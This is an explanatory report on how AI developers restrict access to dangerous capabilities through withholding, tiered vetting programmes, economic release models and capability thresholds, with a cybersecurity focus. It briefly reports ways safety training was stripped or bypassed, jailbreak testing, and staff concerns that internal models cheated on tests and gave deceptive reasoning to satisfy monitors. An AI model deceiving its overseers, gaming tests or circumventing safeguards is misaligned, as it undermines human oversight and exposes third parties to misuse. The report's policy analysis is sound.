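# Restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities: withholding, tiered release and auctions

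## What it means to restrict access to an AI capability

Restricting access to an AI capability means deciding who may use something that a model can do, when, and in what form. The decision is hardest for dual-use capabilities, which can be used both to protect and to harm. Software security is the standard example. Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find previously unknown flaws in widely used programs, and must decide who gets it. Maintainers could use the model to repair their programs, but intruders could use it to break in before the repairs exist.

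Anthropic faced this choice in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), many of them critical. Anthropic attributed this ability directly to the model's broader skill with complex software, which suggests that a developer cannot easily sell a model's programming ability while withholding its ability to break into software. Someone, whether the developer or a government, has to decide who gets access.

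### The options, from closed to open

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, so what the developer can still do after a release depends mostly on where the weights are kept.

| Option | Who can use the capability | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
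| Withholding | Its own staff | All use | Everything | Staff access |
| Small approved group, hosted | Named organisations | Requests from known users | Model, safeguards, membership | Any member's access |
| Tiered release, hosted | Different groups, at different levels | Requests, with more known about users at higher levels | Model, safeguards, the rules for each level | One user, one level or the whole model |
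| General hosted access with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Requests, often from users it has not vetted | Model and safeguards, for everyone at once | Accounts, though a banned user may open another |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Nothing on other people's machines | Future versions only | Nothing |

Withholding means that nobody outside the developer gets access to the model, or to one of its capabilities. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gave Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as examples, and noted the drawback that outsiders can judge such a system only from the samples its developer chooses to show.

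A developer that wants some outside use can limit access to a small group. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, which it offered to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Solaiman considered such gating unreliable when members download the model rather than use it over the internet, because the developer cannot see a member pass the weights to a colleague. Weights can leak even during a short wait before a planned release. In 2022 Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after access opened.

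Under tiered release, different groups get versions with different capabilities or safeguards. Safeguards are trained refusals, classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for signs of harmful use) and monitoring. In November 2026, OpenAI had three access levels for security work: Standard, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Sol refused fewer requests from users at Blue, while GPT-6.2 Astra refused fewer only at Red. GPT-6 Cyber required both Red access and a separate approval.

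With general hosted access, the company doesn't vet users and relies on safeguards instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company can thus release a model and still withhold a capability. For example, everyone may use the model for prose or accounting while a classifier blocks dangerous requests.

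Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how copies are used, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or retire the model. Trained refusals are included in the weights, but Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. Removable safeguards may still be worth having. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release policies, assumes that sophisticated users remove them but casual misusers often do not bother. Open weights also have benefits that no hosted service fully matches, since users can run the model privately, adapt it to a neglected language and audit it without asking permission.

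### How a hosted gate works

Restricting access to a hosted model starts with checking who the applicant is. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also requires individuals to protect their accounts with a physical security key. An approved account is worth stealing because the thief also gets its permissions.

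Anthropic then asks applicants what their security work involves and how they will use the model, and it asks for more evidence as the risk rises. An in-house team that tests its company's systems by attacking them must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. It must also show professional certifications, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. Work for customers needs separate approval. Anthropic also considers whether others could compel an organisation to share its access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These checks establish who applicants are and what they have done before, but their intentions are private information, so the gatekeeper largely has to take their word for them.

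Vetting also takes time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its basic tier within two days and for its offensive-testing tier within two weeks, but in October 2026 high demand was pushing offensive-testing reviews past two weeks.

Approved users get a version of the service that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built the attack workflow and tested it successfully on a local server.

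OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. Restricting access to it therefore mainly controlled who had permission to use the model's abilities, since most of them were already present in GPT-5.5, which everyone could use. A user who got around GPT-5.5's refusals would have had little need for access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Some limits also apply to approved users. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and extortion at every tier, and OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until the user turns them on.

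The developer keeps records of how approved users use the model. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can watch for misuse, and by default its staff must be able to review what the automated systems flag. It makes an exception for organisations that already hold an exemption from retention for certain models, so it presumably has far fewer records to examine if one of them misuses a model. Commey lists the exposure of prompts and outputs to the provider as a drawback of controlled access. If a bank were testing its defences, for example, the log would amount to a list of the bank's weak points.

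The developer can also revoke access after granting it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their holders to reapply. A developer that had sent model weights to the wrong people could not revoke access in this way. Revocation prevents only future use, so users keep any exploits they have already saved.

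### Where these ideas come from

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the others for fear that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI formed partnerships with four academic institutions to study misuse, detection and bias, and it monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that there was some discussion of misuse but minimal evidence of actual misuse, though state-level groups would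 be hard to observe.

This record is only weak support for staged release. Misuse may have stayed rare because of the delay, or because GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing, and the monitoring cannot distinguish between these explanations. The delay also did not stop others from building similar models. Students at Brown University published one before OpenAI had finished its release, partly to show that they could, and a student in Munich built another but decided against publishing it. Such a replica is a substitute, meaning another route to a comparable capability. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy with the smaller model already public and described, since motivated people could reproduce the results.

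Another weakness was that OpenAI chose the early testers itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

GPT-2's staged release was a temporary delay that ended in publication. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a more lasting arrangement, in which developers allow "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a system without handing it over. The developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from evading the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Hosting prevents much of this circumvention, because users who never hold the weights cannot retrain them on their own hardware. However, Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections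 through the developer's own retraining service. A developer can still detect such an attack and cut off the customer.

Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, then set out a gradient of release with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, accessible through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. As release becomes more open, the developer loses control but outsiders have more scope to audit the model. Gating is a separate choice, so a developer can restrict who may download a model or leave a hosted service open to all. Solaiman also recorded the main political objection to gating, that it concentrates power because the organisation controlling access keeps making critical decisions for everybody else.

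These works all deal with far weaker models than those of 2026, and the risks they consider are spam, phishing, disinformation and faked images. The distinction between hosting a model and handing it over applies equally to GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. But the nine uneventful months of GPT-2's delayed release in 2019 provide very little evidence about what a delay prevents when a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws.

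### Private profit and social cost

A developer that chooses among these options looks first to its own gains and losses. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision or the sale. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients bear a cost although they neither sold the model nor bought it. If the hospital uses the model to repair its systems, the patients gain, and they pay the developer nothing for it. Commey writes the aim of a private laboratory as

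U = π − χJ

where π is the profit from a release policy, J is the harm that follows from the policy (with later harm discounted), and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory counts as its own. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation would raise χ. The table works through two invented cases with χ at one tenth, in millions of dollars.

| | Case A: release | Case A: withhold | Case B: broad release | Case B: restricted sale |
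|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | 50 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Users' gain beyond what they pay | 40 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Protection of third parties | 10 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Expected damage to third parties | −200 | 0 | −50 | −10 |
| **Total for society** | **−100** | **0** | **170** | **100** |
| **Developer's own account (U)** | **30** | **0** | **35** | **59** |

In case A the developer earns $50 million and expects to bear $20 million of the damage, so it releases the model, which leaves society $100 million worse off. It would withhold the model only if it had to bear more than a quarter of the damage.

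In case B the developer can sell to a few large firms at a high price or to everyone at a lower one. It prefers the restricted sale. That also looks like the careful choice, and it does lower expected damage by $40 million. But it leaves small firms and their customers unprotected, and society is $70 million worse off than under broad release.

Full liability for harm would correct the developer's decision only in case A. With χ at one, the developer in case A would face a loss of $150 million and withhold the model. In case B, it would lose $10 million from broad release and make $50 million from the restricted sale. Its incentive to restrict would be even stronger than before, because it would now pay for all the harm and still earn nothing for protecting third parties.

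### Who should get it?

There are five different views on who should have access to a dangerous AI capability. Some people would withhold it from everyone outside the developer until safeguards or defences are strong enough. Supporters of a defender-first window would give chosen defenders the model before its wider release, so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers can use it. Others favour broad access, arguing that capable attackers will find substitutes anyway and that most defenders are never selected for restricted access. Some would have a public authority make the decision instead of companies, because it can consider costs and benefits that a seller ignores. Others would allocate access by price or auction, so that it goes to those who value it most, or at least to those who can pay.

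## How AI companies restricted their models in 2026

In 2026 AI companies mostly decided for themselves how to restrict access to dangerous capabilities. For software security, OpenAI asked defenders to apply and prove who they were, while Anthropic chose a group of organisations and gave only them access to a model. By October Anthropic was also taking applications, and OpenAI was reserving its strongest security models for a smaller group of vetted users, so the two programmes had become much alike.

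### An open application and a hand-picked group

OpenAI acted first, launching Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its safeguards could hinder legitimate security work, because the intent behind a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" is unclear. Users who verified their identity faced less interference but still could not write malware or test systems without authorisation. Teams that wanted more permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

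Anthropic announced Project Glasswing two months later, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. They could use it to look for flaws in their own and open-source programs, and to run test attacks on their own systems.

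Members paid little at first because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers maintain programs that many of the large members depend on. It offered everyone else only weaker models, the best of which was then Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

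A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear, objective criteria and automate more of the checking over time, so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones.

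A gatekeeper that hand-picks a consortium identifies the systems that would do the most damage if they failed, and gives the model to whoever maintains them. This directs a scarce and dangerous model to the places where it protects the most third parties, and the gatekeeper has only a few dozen users to watch. But a hospital's security team that Anthropic had never heard of had no obvious way in. An open application gives such teams a way in, and the gatekeeper judges whether each applicant is a genuine defender. However, it admits far more people this way, and it cannot observe their intentions.

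A closed list also invites lobbying. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), reported that organisations privately pressed Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the list, from more than 15 countries and many in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access.

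This time Anthropic described its selection rule, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. Yet Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The enlarged consortium had about 200 members, so it directly reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Many more people benefit when a member repairs a widely used program, but they have to wait for a member to choose that program.

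OpenAI did not extend its principle to its most permissive models either. The April expansion included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI offered it first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Verified defenders got fewer refusals from ordinary models, but verification alone did not give them access to this one. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose activity it could not see, for example because it stored no records of their use or because they came through another company's platform.

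### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with the cyber safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

Separate classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. If they detect any of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. For example, Fable 5 would help a programmer fix a slow database, but a request for a working exploit would go to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the older model. Anthropic considered Fable 5's performance in the other sessions effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.

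For both versions, Anthropic charged $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million tokens of output, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. Because the two versions cost the same, access to the offensive abilities depended on approval rather than price. Customers of both versions also had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days, even businesses that normally allowed no retention.

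Anthropic's condition for a general release contained no measurable threshold, so an outsider could not have predicted when Anthropic would consider it met. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release needed highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it judged its safeguards robust enough. Nothing suggests that the judgement was careless. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic had also said that safeguards should be precise as well as strong, but it released Fable 5 with classifiers that sometimes caught harmless requests and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model.

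A US export-control order soon interrupted access to both models, and Anthropic restored access after the government lifted the controls. On 21 August, Anthropic introduced a different kind of restriction, based on what users can receive rather than who they are. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this restriction in Claude Security, a product for scanning code. A business customer selects code it owns, Mythos 5 searches it in the background, and the customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. A person must approve each repair. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to turn a flaw into an exploit, because the product has no way to send it that request.

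This arrangement lets a company use some of the model's abilities without passing the full vetting. Anthropic began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. This is probably the cheapest way to reach defenders who have no security specialists. The list of flaws is still sensitive, so the restriction depends partly on customers scanning only their own code. Anthropic also put $35 million in credits into a fund for the security of open-source projects, whose maintainers often lack the staff to use such tools well.

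The pairing was still in place in late November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2, the general version, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that are no longer blocked were false alarms, but both the figures and the claim come from the company. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), exploit writing and most biology research.

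### OpenAI's cyber models and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also divided access, but it did so by training separate models for security work and limiting who could use them, whereas Anthropic removed safeguards from a general model.

In May, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber first to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, a rule close to Anthropic's for Glasswing. Axios, in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), cited a source who considered the model roughly equal to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had at first trained it mainly to refuse less. In June, OpenAI released an update that was more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The updated model reproduced 85.6% of known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Because this difference is small, approved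 users still benefited mostly from the model refusing fewer requests.

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue users get general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs. Red users get the models trained for security, which can also develop exploits. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* gives OpenAI's results for requests to chain exploits together, get round a login or gain higher privileges on a machine:

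| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Blue access made almost no difference on these requests, as OpenAI intended, because Blue is for defensive work and the test consists of offensive tasks. But defenders sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real or that a repair holds, and for that they need Red access. The figures depend on how often a model refuses requests as well as on its skill, so they do not mean that GPT-5.6-Cyber was dozens of times more capable than the general model it came from.

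Applicants for either tier must pass the identity checks and make a legal commitment about how they will use the model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* dates the security-key rule for individuals to 1 September. OpenAI also lets approved security firms, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, build its cyber models into their products and services.

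OpenAI applied the same division to its main commercial model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging dangerous capabilities. Earlier cyber models had reached only High, the level below. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers access within days. The public version refused advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI would give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through Daybreak, and by November approved Red users had a version of Astra that refused fewer requests.

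OpenAI has since introduced another specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report of 5 November that the model would go first to a limited number of Red customers. "Thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole, so most participants do not have access to the strongest model.

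Google also limited initial access to a flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). The restriction applied to the whole model, so it also affected customers who wanted Argon for ordinary office work. OpenAI, by contrast, sold Astra widely and limited only its cyber functions.

### Life sciences

OpenAI vets the institutions that use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. The model helps with tasks such as analysing genetic sequences and planning experiments. The Decoder reported that at launch only qualified business customers in the United States could use it. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and confine the model to approved staff in secure, managed systems. Use was free during the preview. Everyone else could install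 a free add-on for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI said the add-on would connect its models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

With these requirements, OpenAI relies on a laboratory's own management to supervise the model's users. A company with a compliance department can meet the requirements much more easily than a scientist working alone. By contrast, an independent security researcher can join Daybreak by proving who they are.

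OpenAI ended the preview on 11 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, eligible organisations anywhere in the world can now apply, and published prices took effect on 5 October. Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement may request access, but buying a subscription does not automatically grant it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

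Anthropic puts separate biology and cyber safeguards on the same model, so approval for security work does not remove the biology safeguards. In June, it planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. By November, researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

### How far the two companies have converged

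On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Before the merger, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, vetted teams in the Cyber Verification Program could use Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful lines, with fewer blocks, while Glasswing members had access to Mythos. The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

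Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised test attacks. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. An independent researcher with a paid personal plan can apply for Defense Access. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations had access to a model of this class, and Anthropic had chosen most of them.

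However, Anthropic's lower tier, like OpenAI's, gives users very little help with a full attack. Help Net Security, in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), reported how Opus 5.5 performed under each tier's safeguards on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the lower tier, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The two companies ran their own tests on different tasks, so the results cannot show which is stricter.

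| Programme | Selection rule | Number admitted | Form of restriction | Stated condition for widening access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October | Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others depend on | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Only members could use Mythos directly | Safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse |
| Cyber Verification Program, since October | Application with identity checks and, at higher tiers, proof of expertise | Per organisation: no default limit at Defense, 75 users at Red Team, 25 at Specialized | Fewer blocks at each higher tier | Monitoring that works on data customers store themselves |
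| Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | Application with identity checks; closer vetting for cyber models | "Thousands" of professionals | Adjusted safeguards at Blue, separate cyber models at Red | Stronger evidence of trust, which OpenAI can check automatically |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with legitimate research and internal controls | US businesses at first; eligible organisations worldwide since September | Approved organisations only | End of the research preview |
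| GPT-6 Astra, at launch | General sale; OpenAI chose who tested the full cyber functions | A small group of testers for those functions | Public version refused advanced cyber requests | Wider access through Daybreak |

Anthropic's published criteria now resemble the objective tests that OpenAI called for in April. For example, a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been in business for a year, publishes information about its services and employs two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Because the criteria are public, a rejected applicant can find out what is missing, and it can apply again after seven days. The organisations lobbying for a place in Glasswing could not easily find out what they lacked.

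Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without new approval for the models they already used. New applicants must prove their authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic tells them that operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. In June, the main reason to admit an organisation had been the damage that an attack on it could cause. Earlier members therefore keep access that an otherwise similar organisation may not be able to get today.

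The remaining differences are mostly in the top tiers. Anthropic accepts only organisations into the tiers above Defense Access, whereas OpenAI's Red tier is also open to approved individuals. Anthropic offers its most capable security model at every tier and varies what it blocks, while OpenAI reserves its specialised models for Red. In early December 2026, Anthropic was still reviewing every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so the company no longer decided alone who got access.

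## The case for withholding a model altogether

People who favour withholding a model start from the fact that revoking a user's access does not undo what the user has already done. If a released model proves dangerous, some of the harm may be permanent, for example if criminals have already copied a hospital's records or strangers have the weights. A developer that waits can study the model first and still release it later.

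By November 2026 some employees of the leading companies thought their own models should be withheld. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who saw a fast-growing gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* said staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to keep training new ones at all. They worried that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can also teach it to cheat on them. They were also worried because the most advanced internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

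OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November for limiting the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them. But Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting to release a model can be worth more than releasing it immediately. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it immediately earns 10 in the first year. After that, it earns 100 if it is safe or causes a loss of 300 if it is dangerous. The expected value of releasing it immediately is 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 30. If the developer instead waits a year to learn whether the model is safe, and releases it only if it is, the developer gives up the first 10 but avoids the possible loss.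 The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 100 = 80.

A rival might release a similar model and cause the same loss anyway. If this happens with probability r when the model proves dangerous, waiting is worth 80 − 60r. Waiting is therefore the better choice until r reaches about 83%. The table shows how this and other changes affect the example.

| Change to the example | Release now | Wait a year |
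|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 80 |
| A rival causes the same loss half the time | 30 | 50 |
| A year of tests catches half of dangerous models | 30 | 50 |
| A year of tests reveals nothing | 30 | 20 |
| The developer can undo most of the harm, so the loss is only 30 | 84 | 80 |

If the developer learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble later and has lost the first year's earnings. But if the tests pass every safe model, they only need to catch more than one in six dangerous ones to make waiting the better choice.

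Waiting is also not worthwhile if the loss is below 50, so the argument is strongest for open weights, which a developer can never recall. With a hosted model, the developer can at least stop further use.

A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the loss would also count it as 30. It would release the model at once, even though society would be better off by 50 if it waited.

### An economic model of slow adoption

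In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

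A planner who cares about society as a whole should adopt the new technology in a sector when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − G)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, G and g are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is what the sector gains immediately by switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains what the sector would lose in that case, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage (δ) exceeds the output of the new one. Both terms are totals over all future years, discounted at the rate ρ.

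As the years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's lead grows. One sector after another then meets the condition, starting with those where the technology could do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial probability of disaster and, if one is coming, an expected wait of 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Faster growth delays full adoption because a more capable technology does more damage. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so the loss from a short delay is small by comparison.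 The 20% is simply double the median answer in a survey of experts about existential risk, so these figures are not a forecast.

With these numbers, the condition rules out adoption in every sector for about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. This apparent case for withholding the technology altogether depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that both technologies start out equally good, which means early adopters would gain almost nothing. If the new one were more than 25% better from the start, the least harmful sectors should adopt it immediately. For a technology that is already much better, the model therefore supports something closer to Anthropic's sale of Fable 5 with its cyber functions blocked.

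In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. If the government cannot set such taxes, it can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Changing the assumptions can weaken or reverse these results. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but faster growth becomes a reason to speed up adoption. If regulation or other measures can prevent misuse, faster adoption can be the best policy. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that society might learn more from early use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but that early use might also increase the risk.

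The assumption about learning is the hardest to accept for a withheld AI model. Tests inside a company can show whether a model follows instructions or can write an exploit, but they are much less useful for predicting what criminals would do with it or how quickly hospitals would install security fixes. A developer may have to let some outsiders use the model to find out.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models two competing technologies and finds that, in many scenarios, making companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance. But a company cannot pay for a loss larger than everything it owns, and losses of that size are the main reason for withholding a model.

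### Capability thresholds

Companies have turned the argument for waiting into capability thresholds. A developer promises not to proceed with a model that has certain dangerous abilities until adequate safeguards are in place, rather than waiting for a fixed period. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of the elements it listed was a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appeared before the safeguards were ready.

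OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI therefore defines the thresholds, tests the model and decides what counts as sufficient.

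A developer may still release a model that has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When GPT-6 Astra reached this level, OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber functions.

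OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring required about 20% extra computing. By November OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow down releases.

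In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the invented example, this amounts to assuming that r, the probability that a rival would release a dangerous model and cause the same loss, is high when rivals are close behind. But a rival could be only weeks behind and still withhold its model.

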